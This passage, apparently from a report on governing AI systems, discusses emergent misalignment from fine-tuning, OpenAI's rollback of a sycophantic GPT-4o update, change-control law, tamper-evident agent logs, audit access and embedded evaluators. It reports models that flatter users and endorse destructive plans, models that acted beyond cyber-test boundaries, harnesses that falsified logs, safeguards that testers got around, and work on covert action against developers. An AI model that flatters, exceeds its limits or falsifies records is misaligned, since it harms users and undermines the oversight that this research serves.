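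In Nadaf's own tests on a 14-billion-weight model, training on insecure code produced harmful answers 1.8 to 5.2 per cent of the time, while the security-course version produced them 4.5 to 8.0 per cent of the time. The control therefore did not have the effect it had on GPT-4o. These rates are low and come from one small model, so they are weak evidence against the original finding, but they do mean that developers should not count on a harmless explanation in the training data to keep the effects narrow.

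A company that fine-tunes its paying agent on old records, in which employees often skipped the confirmation call, could in principle change more than how the agent handles invoices. Wang and colleagues mixed good and bad examples to find how much bad data causes such broader changes. Mild misalignment appeared when 25 per cent of the health advice was wrong, or when 75 per cent of the programming examples were bad. The suspicious feature was already more active at 5 per cent bad data, before the tests found any harmful answers, so monitoring it could warn a provider early. Ordinary human-written data caused broad misalignment only when the fine-tuned model had become slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned. The company's records would probably do less damage than the deliberately bad data in these experiments, but it should still check them before training.

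#### Reversing the damage

Wang and colleagues found the damage easy to reverse. Fine-tuning the insecure-code model on about 120 examples of secure code almost eliminated the harmful answers. Fine-tuning it on correct health advice reduced them to 0.5 per cent but did less to correct the original fault, as the model still wrote insecure code more often than one repaired with secure code. On a wider set of tests, some harmful behaviours were still above their pre-damage level at the end of the repair.

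Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, dispute how quick such repairs are. They too saw a misaligned model recover within about 40 training examples of safe financial advice. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and once they matched the lengths, the rapid recovery largely disappeared. Wang and colleagues tested a different model, so both results may be right. Even so, a provider that sees harmful answers vanish after a few dozen examples should check whether it has changed the model's judgment or only its style.

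#### How much testing is enough

After correcting a model, a developer has to test it for far more than the original fault. Carrasco-Farré warns that a misaligned model may still refuse openly harmful requests while giving harmful answers to innocent ones, so a test made up only of harmful requests can miss the problem. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) reports that harmless fine-tuning can make a model look safer or less safe depending on the test and the grader. For example, training a model to answer only yes or no can leave it unable to write coherent longer answers, so its safety score means little. *SafeTune* (2026), a software library for repairing fine-tuned models, therefore runs several safety tests.

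Detecting a rare fault takes many tests. If a corrected agent mishandles one payment in a thousand, the chance that it handles all of n independent test payments correctly is 0.999ⁿ, which falls below 5 per cent only when n reaches about 3,000. Such an agent would probably pass a test of 500 payments, yet if it made 10,000 payments a day, it would mishandle about ten of them. Even 3,000 successful test payments are not evidence that the agent answers employees' questions about their pensions correctly.

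### The flattering GPT-4o update

Change control means deciding who may change a system, what evidence they need first, and how to reverse the change if it goes wrong. OpenAI had such a procedure in April 2025, when it released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT excessively flattering. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the updated model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

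OpenAI had changed what it rewarded in training. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) reports that the company gave too much weight to users' thumbs-up ratings. People tend to like agreement, so a model rewarded for their approval can learn to agree too readily. The software trained the model exactly as OpenAI had specified, so there was no faulty line of code to find.

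Before release, the update did well in OpenAI's standard evaluations and in a trial with a small number of users, but none of the tests OpenAI used to decide on a release measured flattery. Some of its expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company gave more weight to the positive figures. The trial had the same weakness as the training, since both relied on whether users liked the answers. Releasing the update gradually would not have helped unless OpenAI had also looked for something besides users' approval.

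The wider public noticed within days. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes widespread reports that the model praised almost any idea, and even supported delusions and destructive plans. OpenAI responded in two steps:

| Date in April 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 25 | OpenAI releases the update |
| 27 | OpenAI changes the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery |
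| 28 | OpenAI begins to restore the earlier version |
| 29 | The earlier version is back for free users, with paying users due later that day |

The whole reversal took four days. OpenAI spent the first two or three detecting the problem and deciding what to do. Using an instruction as a stopgap was sensible because it took effect while engineers prepared the slower change. OpenAI could go back only because it had kept the earlier version in working order.

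This was still a correction after the fact. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* put ChatGPT's weekly users at 500 million, and restoring the old model could not undo anything users had already done on the newer model's advice. The preventive measure came later, when OpenAI concluded that problems of personality and behaviour should be "launch blocking", as quoted by Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI. A bad result on flattery should now be able to stop a release even if all other results have improved.

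### Approving changes in advance

A manufacturer that significantly changes an authorised medical device normally needs a new decision from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). For AI software that learns from new data, this could mean an application for every update. In December 2022, Congress gave the FDA explicit power to approve future changes in advance through a predetermined change control plan.

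Under the FDA's guidance, a manufacturer's plan has three parts. The first describes the changes it intends to make. The second is a protocol for collecting data, retraining the model, testing it and releasing the update. The third assesses the benefits and risks of the changes, alone and in combination. Suppose a company sells software that looks for tumours in scans, and plans to retrain it for a new type of scanner. The protocol might require the new version to find at least 90 per cent of tumours in a fixed set of scans, without more false alarms than before. The company could release a version that met both requirements without another application, but would have to keep the old one if the new version found only 88 per cent. A change outside the plan, such as using the software on children when the FDA authorised it for adults, normally needs another FDA review.

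The pass mark is set before the company has a new version it wants to sell. OpenAI, by contrast, had to weigh its testers' unease against good figures when the update was ready for release. But such a plan covers only failures that somebody foresaw, and GPT-4o would have passed one that did not test for flattery. The method suits a tumour detector because its task is narrow and doctors agree on what counts as an error. A general-purpose model can fail in too many ways for a fixed list to cover.

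The EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to assess whether it meets the Act's requirements before putting it on the market. The provider must repeat the assessment after a "substantial modification", which is a change that the original assessment did not foresee and that affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. If a system continues to learn in use, changes that the provider determined in advance and documented do not count as substantial.

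An operator can also take on the provider's duties by making a substantial modification. A bank that fine-tunes a credit-rating system it has bought might take on these duties without realising it. The bank has to judge whether its change affects the system's accuracy or robustness, and emergent misalignment shows how hard that can be to predict. The bank would be safest running the full set of tests after any fine-tuning and then deciding whether the change was substantial.

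As a rule of thumb, the European Commission's 2025 guidelines treat a company that modifies a general-purpose model as the provider of a new one if the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used for the original training. Meta reports about 7 million chip-hours for training Llama 3.3 70B, so the threshold would be over 2 million. In the fine-tuning runs described above, little more than an hour on one chip was enough to cause broad misalignment. The rule spares small companies from heavy duties, but computing power is a poor measure of how far a change alters a model's behaviour.

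### When AI systems develop AI systems

All of these procedures assume that people propose the changes, or at least have time to examine them. AI companies increasingly use their own models for this work. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude "led" 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. The work remained under human supervision. Anthropic measured the share itself, using its own models to rate the work, and nobody outside the company has confirmed the figure. It does not show how much of the work people understood before they approved it.

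So far, AI has sped up research less than that share might suggest. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic said in its August risk report that its research was significantly faster with AI help, but that it did not yet believe it was moving twice as fast. One reason may be that people still check the results. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has become the company's bottleneck as Claude produces more code.

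Suppose engineers can carefully review 100 changes a week, and AI help raises the number of proposed changes from 100 to 400 a week. The engineers can give each change a quarter of the usual time, approve three quarters of them unread, or let the excess changes wait. Making changes wait preserves human control but gives up most of the extra speed, so a company racing its competitors will be tempted to shorten the reviews.

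AI reviewers could reduce the burden on human reviewers. In Anthropic's experiment, its classifier caught far more of the dangerous commands than the human testers did. But if the model that reviews a change comes from the same training as the model that wrote it, the reviewer may miss the very faults that the writer tends to introduce. This risk is greatest in safety research, where a mistake could weaken the methods people rely on to find other mistakes. Anthropic has been developing AI agents for this research, called automated alignment researchers, which study how to make AI systems behave as intended.

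People can still keep meaningful control if they focus their limited time on the decisions that shape the model most. Someone who asked what users' ratings would teach OpenAI's model might have predicted the flattery, which reading every line of the training software would not have revealed. In the emergent misalignment experiments, the harm also came from the training data. Human approval is therefore most valuable for the choice of data, the reward and the tests that decide whether a model is released. An AI agent can write much of the other code without deciding what the next model learns to do, provided it cannot change the data, reward or tests without that approval.

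The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* describes three futures Anthropic has outlined. In the first, progress stalls, which the company thinks unlikely. In the second, AI does most of the work while people keep setting its direction, and Anthropic sees itself at this stage now. In the third, AI systems improve themselves without people, a process known as recursive self-improvement.

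Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reports that California's November recommendations would let the state cap the development and use of recursive self-improvement, which it describes as a model designing its own successor without human input. CalMatters, a Californian news organisation, adds that developers would have to disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development. According to Al Bayan, officials could restrict that use if it carried catastrophic risks.

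A cap would be more preventive than a shutdown order, because it could take effect before the dangerous model exists. But it would need a workable definition of "without human input". If the phrase means that no person takes part, a company could avoid the cap by having one employee approve everything. The same token oversight weakens rules on automated decisions. A limit on Claude's "lead" share would depend on ratings from the company it restricts. Outsiders can measure computing power more easily, which makes the disclosure requirement the most practical part of the plan. But a cap on computing would mainly slow large automated projects, and it would miss a short fine-tuning run that makes a model's behaviour worse. To control those changes, the state would also have to require that a named person, with the time and authority to refuse, approve any change to a released model's weights.

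## Records that let others check the control

A rule that a named person must approve every change to a model means little unless an outsider can confirm that she did. Similarly, if the company tells its insurer that a manager approves every transfer above €10,000 by the paying agent, the insurer needs evidence that doesn't depend on the company's word.

Some claims are too vague for any evidence to settle. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, argues that a claim about an agent has to name the policy and its version, the actions and period covered, the records that would settle the claim and who writes them, and the rule for reaching a verdict. "Our agent is safe" fails this test. "A manager approved every transfer above €10,000 in March, under version 3 of the payment policy" would pass if the company also named the records that would settle it and who writes them.

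### What a record should hold

For the forged €40,000 transfer, a useful record would contain roughly this:

| Field | Entry | What a reviewer can check with it |
|---|---|---|
| Versions | The model, instructions and payment policy in force | Whether the company ran the system it had tested |
| Inputs | The forged email and invoice | What led the agent to propose the payment |
| Proposed action | Pay €40,000 to the new account | Whether the agent itself made the mistake |
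| Checks | Account not on the register, so hold | Whether the automatic limit worked |
| Human decision | Who decided, what she saw, what she chose | Whether a person with authority reviewed it |
| Times | When each step happened | Whether she had long enough |
| Result | The bank's notice that it cancelled the transfer | Whether the decision took effect |

*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes a logging system with similar fields. It stores the model's proposed action separately from the command that ran, because intervening software can change or block the action. It also stores the approval request as the person saw it, so that a reviewer can tell, for example, whether a manager who approved an invoice was shown that the account number was new.

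The recorder leaves out the model's written reasoning because it varies between models, it may contain private material, and the provider may forbid customers to log it. Written reasoning can also misrepresent how the model reached its decision, so the proposed action is stronger evidence of what the agent did.

Small omissions can make a log useless. Zhao points out that a September 2026 draft internet standard on agent identity requires seven fields in each log entry, including the action requested, but doesn't require details such as the recipient. An entry recording that an agent requested a payment would not show whether the money went to a supplier or a thief.

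A reviewer of such a log needs to know whether it records every event, whether anyone has altered it, and whether it shows that a person could have intervened. The "tamper-proof" logs that companies often advertise are protected only against alteration.

### Detecting alteration with a hash chain

A hash function turns a record of any length into a short code. In a hash chain, software computes each entry's code from that entry's record and the previous entry's code. *NovaFabric* (2026), another logging system for agents, credits Haber and Stornetta with inventing this technique to time-stamp documents.

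A toy version is simple enough to work by hand. Multiply the previous code by 7, add the payment in euros, divide by 997 and keep the remainder. Starting from a code of 1, three payments give:

| Payment | Calculation | Code | Code if the second payment is changed to €2,500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| €4,000 | 7 × 1 + 4,000 = 4,007 | 19 | 19 |
| €12,500 | 7 × 19 + 12,500 = 12,633 | 669 | 639 |
| €900 | 7 × 669 + 900 = 5,583 | 598 | 388 |

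Suppose an employee changes the second payment to €2,500 to hide that it exceeded the cap. An auditor who recomputes the chain gets 639 for that entry, but the log still has 669. If the employee replaces that code too, the auditor gets 388 for the third entry instead of the recorded 598. To hide the change, the employee has to recompute every code from the second entry to the end of the log.

The toy rule is too weak for real use because a payment of €11,503 produces the same code as one of €12,500. Real logs use functions such as SHA-256, which produces codes 256 binary digits long. Nobody knows a practical way to find two records with the same SHA-256 code.

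Each code in a log can also depend on a secret key, so that an intruder without the key cannot compute valid codes. *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (2026) reports a test of five kinds of tampering with such a chain, including deleting, reordering and forging entries. The check caught all 500 attempts, as expected mathematically when the forger lacks the key. However, a company that holds the key to its own log can rewrite the whole log and give every entry a valid code.

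### Outside timestamps

The company cannot rewrite the log unnoticed if someone else already holds the log's latest code. In the example, the altered chain ending in 388 is internally consistent, but an auditor who received the code 598 in March can see that it is not the chain the company had then. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a system for controlling agents' permissions, lets operators copy the latest code to outside storage for this reason. The outside party matters more than the technology. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) notes that an append-only log run by the operator can provide evidence of tampering, but auditors still have to trust the operator.

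A timestamping service signs the code together with the time it arrived. This proves that the log up to that entry existed by then. The company can still rewrite anything it has added since the last timestamp, so the interval between timestamps matters. Suppose a manager's approval enters the log at 10:00, the service stamps the log at 10:05, and the bank's records show the payment leaving at 10:20. The approval record must have existed before the payment. If the company stamps its log only at midnight, somebody could have added the approval that afternoon, after the payment had left.

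Frequent deposits can require little computing, storage or money. Bindschaedler and colleagues combine the codes of 100 events into one and publish it on a blockchain, a public ledger that no single party controls. In their tests, the whole system added about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per event, and publication cost $2.30 per 100,000 events. If each of the agent's 10,000 daily payments were one event, the company would need about half a second of extra computing, 5 megabytes of storage and 23 cents a day. An auditor could check one payment against the published code using only seven other codes, without seeing the other 99 events. The researchers recommend a blockchain mainly for parties who have not agreed on anyone to trust. A company and its insurer could instead agree on a timestamping service.

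Logs can also hold personal data that the company must eventually delete. In *aiAuthZ*, the chain covers digests of the content and the decisions, while the content is stored in separate encrypted fields. The company can erase those fields after the retention period, and auditors can still verify the chain.

### Events that never entered the record

Suppose the agent makes a fourth payment and the logging software doesn't record it. The codes 19, 669 and 598 are still correct. A timestamp doesn't reveal the omission, because the log is already incomplete when the timestamping service receives its code. Bindschaedler and colleagues state that their recorder does not guarantee completeness.

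In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied harnesses, the programs that run an agent's model, carry out its tool calls and usually write its log. They gave one harness a hash chain and made it write false records in 28 runs. It left out the model's reply in half of the runs and invented a sentence in the other half. The chain passed verification all 28 times.

Records can also be incomplete without intent to deceive. SWE-agent, a widely used programming agent, left tool calls out of its log in 19 of 28 runs with one model. Its harness rejected some of the model's replies and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection, so the log looked complete. None of the 16 agent frameworks that Dai and colleagues examined kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it.

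Close reading is an unreliable way to detect altered records. When researchers made one careful change to each of 115 records, a panel of people recognised 37 per cent of the altered copies. One AI reader recognised 85 per cent, but it also wrongly flagged 42 per cent of the originals as altered.

Comparing the log with a second one worked much better. The researchers kept a separate ledger of what passed between the harness and the model, and compared the two automatically. Under rules fixed beforehand, the comparison caught 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 clean records. The result comes from programming tasks in a controlled environment, where nothing bypassed the ledger.

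The bank already keeps that second record for the agent that makes payments. Comparing the bank statement with the agent's log reveals transfers missing from the log and logged transfers that failed or never happened. The comparison covers every payment only if the agent has no other way to pay, such as a company credit card.

Zhao proves a general version of this point. An agent that made three approved payments in March would have the same log if it had also made a fourth without approval and left it out. So no rule that uses only that log can correctly confirm that a manager approved every payment. But a single payment without approval is enough to disprove the claim, provided the approval log is complete.

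Approvals need an independent record as well. In a teaching example that Zhao constructed, a company says that a person approves every external email. The log of one email contains a user's confirmation in the agent's chat window, but the server that issues permissions has no matching approval. The company's policy requires that approval, so the email disproves the claim. For another email, the server's log has been lost, and Zhao's verdict is "undecidable", because a missing record does not show that the approval was missing. Zhao has not yet measured how well auditors perform with the method.

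### Evidence that a person could have intervened

A complete and unaltered log may still not show whether anybody could have stopped a payment. In the July technical report *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings*, Janssen (2026) argues that a record can establish such a fact only if it identifies events by their legally relevant type and contains the relation between events on which the answer depends. To show that a person could intervene, that relation must include her authority and usable time at the moment of decision.

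A log might contain only "10:00 transfer queued, 11:00 transfer sent, action permitted". If the clerk saw the transfer at 10:30, needed ten minutes to telephone the supplier and one to cancel, and had permission to cancel until the end of the day, she could have stopped it by 10:41. If her permission had expired at 10:15, she could not have stopped it, but the log would be the same. To show whether the clerk could have stopped a transfer, the company also has to record who was on duty, when the alert reached her, what her account allowed at that moment, and when the hold ended.

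This is hard to dispute logically, partly because Janssen defines a bare log as one that lacks the missing information. Janssen accepts that the criterion would be trivial if companies' logs already contained this information. Janssen plans an experiment in which three panels of experts try to answer the same questions, one with bare logs, one with logs that also show how events are connected, and one with logs that show both these connections and legal types, but gives no results yet. The information could also be spread over several sources, such as a staff rota and the bank's access records, as long as an auditor can match them by time.

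Janssen claims only that such information is necessary. A company could falsify it, or accurately record authority that nobody dared to use. The employees who processed Robodebt notices had formal power to overrule the system, so a log of their permissions would have looked reassuring. A stronger record would include how many planted forgeries the clerk cancelled before their holds ended.

IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, makes a similar point about the EU AI Act. Companies tend to offer an organisational chart as proof of human oversight, but IAPP wants the reviewer's name, her authority to decide, the event that triggers intervention, the escalation route, and a record of what happened when the system behaved abnormally.

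### Attestation by secure hardware

An auditor may also want to know which program produced a record. Attestation is cryptographic evidence that a stated program ran on a stated machine. Processors that support it contain a secret key, which the manufacturer vouches for with a certificate. When a program starts in the protected part of the processor, the hardware computes a hash of its code. The auditor sends a random number, and the hardware signs the hash and the number together. The auditor then checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate and compares the hash with that of the approved program. The random number prevents the company from reusing an old reply.

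The company could use attestation to prove that it was running the version of its payment software that refuses unconfirmed accounts. If the hash also covers the model's weights, the reply shows that the model is the one the provider tested. Attestation does not show that the software is free of errors, that the model behaves well, or that the invoice was genuine. It also does not rule out a second agent running on an ordinary machine. The bank could block payment orders from such an agent by accepting orders only from an attested program, which would make attestation a preventive control.

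The protection slows a model only slightly. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek et al., 2025) measured a throughput loss of 4 to 8 per cent on Nvidia's H100 chips, and the loss shrank as the chips processed more text at once. Physical security is the weaker point. In the *TEE.fail* attack, also from 2025, researchers extracted attestation keys from Intel and AMD systems by connecting equipment that cost less than $1,000 to the machine's memory. This requires physical access, which an intruder on the internet lacks, but the company that owns the machine has it and may be the party under audit.

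### Zero-knowledge proofs of a model's output

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a calculation is correct without revealing the secret numbers in it, and it does not rely on a chip to keep a key safe. The provider first publishes a commitment, a code that fixes the model's weights without disclosing them. It then generates a proof that the committed weights produce the stated output for a given input. An auditor can check the proof without seeing the weights.

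Checking a calculation can take much less work than repeating it. Most of a model's work consists of multiplying matrices, which are tables of numbers. Suppose a provider claims that A times B equals C, where each matrix has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns. Computing the product the usual way takes a billion multiplications. An auditor can instead choose a random column of numbers r and compare A(Br) with Cr, which takes three million. A wrong C is very unlikely to pass this check. Proof systems for AI models use related checks and add cryptography to hide the weights.

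The difficulty is that proofs are slow to generate. Sun, Li and Zhang's *zkLLM* (2024) reported a proof for a model with 13 billion weights in under 15 minutes. Qu and colleagues' *zkGPT* (2025) needed less than 25 seconds for GPT-2, a far smaller model from 2019 that normally runs in a fraction of a second. If each of the agent's 10,000 daily payments required a 15-minute proof, the company would need more than a hundred machines running continuously. An auditor who picked 100 payments at random afterwards would need 25 hours of one machine's time, but those proofs would come too late to stop a payment.

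Even a perfect proof of inference shows only that a particular model produced a given output, such as "pay the new account", from a given input. It does not show that the payment was right, that the company's software acted on the output, or that the company disclosed every output. Most proof systems also replace the model's decimal arithmetic with whole-number arithmetic, so the provider has to use the same rounded version in its service. Most companies will learn more by checking their records against the bank statement. The proofs are more useful to a customer who suspects that a provider has substituted a cheaper model.

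### What the law requires companies to record

The EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. According to the European Commission's *Article 12* page, the logs must help identify risks and substantial modifications, and support monitoring by the provider and the operator. The Act lists specific contents only for remote biometric identification logs, which must include the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result.

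Article 19, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires providers to keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. Article 26 sets the same minimum for operators, according to the European Commission. Six months may be too short for a rejected loan applicant who learns a year later that others in her district were also rejected. A bank that kept its logs for only six months would have to argue that this period suited the purpose of a system for deciding on loans.

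These duties do not begin before December 2027, so there is still time to specify what a good log contains. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that the usual entries, such as inputs, outputs, tool calls and errors, do not show how people delegated work to the system or oversaw it. Standards could fill part of the gap. ISO/IEC 24970 will set out common requirements for logging in AI systems and an information model, according to CEN-CENELEC's *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* page. A companion European standard, prEN 18229-1, will connect that technical work to the Act, according to Smith's *Two standards, one architecture* (2026). A company that follows the finished European standards will be presumed to comply. Zhao reports that in September 2026 the ISO/IEC standard was still a final draft and its companion was awaiting approval.

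Article 92 of the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, lets the Commission's AI Office evaluate general-purpose AI models, which can serve many different tasks. It may do so to judge compliance when the provider's documents are not enough, or to investigate systemic risks. The Commission may appoint independent experts and request access to the model, including its source code. A provider that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

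Jefferson Public Radio reports that California Governor Newsom has also accelerated laws that create a register of AI auditors and set standards for them. The laws appear to be AB 1405, which proposed the register, and SB 813, which proposed that private "independent verification organisations" assess AI developers. An early version of SB 813 would have given certified developers a defence against some lawsuits. This would have given developers a reason to seek certification, but also to choose the most lenient certifier.

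### How much access an auditor needs

In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), Casper, Ezell and colleagues argue that auditors cannot judge a model well with black-box access alone. They want auditors to have white-box access, which would let them search for failures more efficiently, trace their causes, and fine-tune the model to bring out hidden abilities. They also want auditors to have "outside-the-box" access to training data, code, documentation and the developer's own test results.

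Experiments support some kinds of access more than others. White-box tools helped little in *AuditBench*, but the British auditors found one deliberately underperforming model only after they could train it further. A developer's documents on how it trained and tested its model may be more useful at present than the model's activations, because people already know how to read documents.

Developers reply that wider access increases the risk that someone will steal the weights or reveal trade secrets. Casper and colleagues propose that auditors work through restricted software interfaces or on the developer's premises, under contracts like those in other industries. These measures reduce the risk of theft, but testing itself can be dangerous. OpenAI (2026) reported in August that models had acted beyond the intended boundaries of cyber evaluations at two outside testing partners. An outside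 tester of a powerful model therefore needs a sandbox and emergency stop as good as the developer's.

Important claims can go unverified when outside testers have too little access. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) describes how the UK's AI Security Institute found a way around all of GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards after six hours of expert testing. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but the institute could not properly test the final configuration before release, so the public had only OpenAI's word that the fix worked.

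### Who pays the auditor

An auditor with full access may still hesitate to criticise a company that pays for the audit and can choose another firm next year. Anthropic named the consultancy Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, an outside team that works inside the company. Anthropic pays Accenture directly for this work, and the two companies already have a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developers they assess.

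An evaluator that takes no payment from a developer still faces some pressure, because it depends on the developer for access. Rif Saurous of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with developers so that the developers will continue to work with them.

California's expert panel proposes that the state license auditors, revoke the licences of those who lose their independence, and consider choosing each developer's auditor. If the state chose, a developer could no longer reward a lenient auditor with more work or shut out a strict one. The panel also suggests a surcharge on audit fees to fund public computing. The surcharge could discourage audits unless the law requires them, which the panel also recommends.

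Independent criticism is possible even without such rules. METR reviewed the part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report on AI systems that speed up AI research, and said publicly that the evidence there did not adequately support the conclusion. METR (2026) objected in particular to a staff survey, which it considered weak evidence about the level of risk. Anthropic kept working with METR and later gave it more access.

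### Embedded evaluators since September 2026

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to place independent evaluators inside the company, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to do the same. On 29 September, six technology companies signed a voluntary White House accord that includes work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", as quoted in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026).

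Anthropic's arrangement with METR is the more extensive so far. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that in October six METR researchers received company computers, office space and internal tools comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture details. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes. It can require redactions in narrow categories it defined beforehand, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. By contrast, evaluators at the lowest of Anthropic's three access levels need the company's approval to publish.

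The exclusion of architecture could matter. GPT-6 Astra's looped design is one reason people worry that they will lose the ability to read models' reasoning, and evaluators who are not allowed to learn about such a design would have to infer it from the model's behaviour. The team is also small. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs welcomes the step but says that six people cannot audit a whole laboratory. The team will have to choose what to examine, so its reports should state what it left out.

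OpenAI's plans began with a dispute over its dismissal of three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), but OpenAI disputes this. Whoever is right, employees who fear for their jobs will tell an embedded evaluator less.

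On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo will have six people inside the company for four months to examine whether training encouraged models to work covertly against their developers, whether models have tried to do so, and whether OpenAI's monitoring would detect it. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but it cannot request a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

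In the AI newsletter commentary *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi praises the choice of organisations but argues that these terms fall short of the employee-level access Altman promised. The description of the access supports that criticism. Assessors receive some of the resources that OpenAI's researchers use, depending on what each evaluation needs. If evaluators have to request each document, they must already suspect what it contains. Anthropic instead gave METR's team broad access with listed exceptions.

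According to METR's list of publications, one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another non-profit group, spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its internal agents. In October they reported several new vulnerabilities. OpenAI can fix these before an agent exploits them, so the audit may prevent harm directly.

Other audits will prevent harm only if somebody acts on them in time. The reported terms give evaluators access and a right to publish, but no power to delay a release. A developer could give them that power by committing not to release a model until they have tested its final version. Such a commitment would have applied to the untested repair to GPT-5.5.

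## What control costs in speed, money and performance

A developer that delays a release until evaluators have tested the final version loses sales in the meantime. Every other form of control takes staff time or computation, and sometimes stops harmless work.

### When a check pays for itself

Checking an action before it takes effect pays if

harm rate × detection rate × loss > cost of the check + cost of false stops.

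Suppose an AI agent updates a company's live customer database, and one update in 10,000 does damage that costs $50,000 to repair. (All figures here are invented.) Without a check, the company loses an average of $5.00 per update. An engineer who costs $120 an hour spends 30 seconds reviewing each update, which costs $1.00. She catches 60 per cent of the harmful updates, which prevents an average loss of $3.00 per update. She also wrongly stops 2 per cent of the harmless ones, and each false stop costs $20 in delay and explanation, or about $0.40 per update. After these costs, the review saves the company $1.60 per update.

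If a better agent does damage only once in 100,000 updates, the same review still costs $1.40 but prevents only $0.30 of loss on average, even though each failure is as severe as before. At these costs, the review breaks even when about one update in 21,000 is harmful.

As agents improve, companies have a financial reason to stop reviewing their work. Stopping is sensible if they know the harm rate, but a short record without accidents is weak evidence of that rate, just as a short run of test payments is weak evidence about a corrected agent. After 20,000 clean updates, the true rate could still be as high as one in 6,700, and at that rate review is well worth its cost. The company would need about 64,000 clean updates to be reasonably sure that it could drop the review, and would have to restart the count after any significant change to the model.

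### Rare catastrophes and harm to outsiders

For a rare catastrophe, nobody can collect a long enough record to estimate how often it happens. If an agent adjusts settings on a power grid and one adjustment in 10 million causes a $1 billion blackout, the same review would prevent $60 of expected loss per adjustment for $1.40. But if the true rate is one in 10 billion, the review would prevent only six cents. Two engineers could disagree about the rate by that factor of a thousand and have no data to settle it, since even 30 million adjustments without a blackout would only rule out rates above one in 10 million.

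The detection rate is also doubtful. A person who reviewed 120 adjustments an hour for 2,000 hours a year would see one harmful adjustment in about forty years, and would probably stop looking for it long before then.

One response is to reduce the possible loss. If the grid software refuses any adjustment that could affect more than one district, the worst blackout becomes much smaller, and nobody has to know how often the agent makes mistakes. Such a limit also costs very little per action, so it can be worthwhile at harm rates far too low to justify a human reviewer. This is better than ignoring the probability and guarding against the worst case, which, taken literally, would justify any check at any price, because somebody can always imagine a worse disaster.

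A company's calculation also leaves out losses that other people bear. If customers bear 90 per cent of the $50,000 loss in the database example, the review saves the company only $0.30 per update and costs it $1.40. The company will drop the review, although it prevents $3.00 of total harm per update.

Making companies pay for the harm they cause would correct this, but only up to what they own. Steven Shavell, a legal economist, described this limit in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). A company with $10 million in assets cannot lose more than $10 million, whatever damage it does. It would therefore value the review of the grid agent at $0.60 per adjustment instead of $60, and would save money by skipping it. This is a reason to require insurance, or the control itself, where an accident could cost more than the company is worth. Even full responsibility for losses may not be enough.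 Knight Capital bore the losses from its faulty trading software, yet it had no working limit on them.

### How many reviewers an agent needs

At 30 seconds a review, one person can review 120 actions an hour, so an agent that takes 600 actions an hour needs five reviewers. If the agent runs day and night, keeping five reviewers on duty requires 21 people working forty-hour weeks.

Five reviewers is also the minimum, because each would have to work without pause and any backlog would never clear. A standard queueing formula, which assumes that actions arrive at random and review times vary widely, gives an average wait of about 18 seconds with six reviewers and 5 seconds with seven. If the company employs only two, they have 12 seconds for each action, and approval fatigue is likely to reduce the detection rate further.

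A company can reduce this work by choosing which updates people review. The table compares four arrangements for 10,000 updates, again with invented figures. In the third, people review the riskiest tenth of updates, which contains 80 per cent of the harmful ones. In the fourth, an automatic check costs two cents per update, catches half of the harmful updates and wrongly stops 1 per cent of the harmless ones.

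| Arrangement | Human reviews | Loss prevented | Cost, with false stops | Net gain | Net gain if harm is ten times rarer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review everything | 10,000 | $30,000 | $14,000 | $16,000 | −$11,000 |
| Review a random 5% | 500 | $1,500 | $700 | $800 | −$550 |
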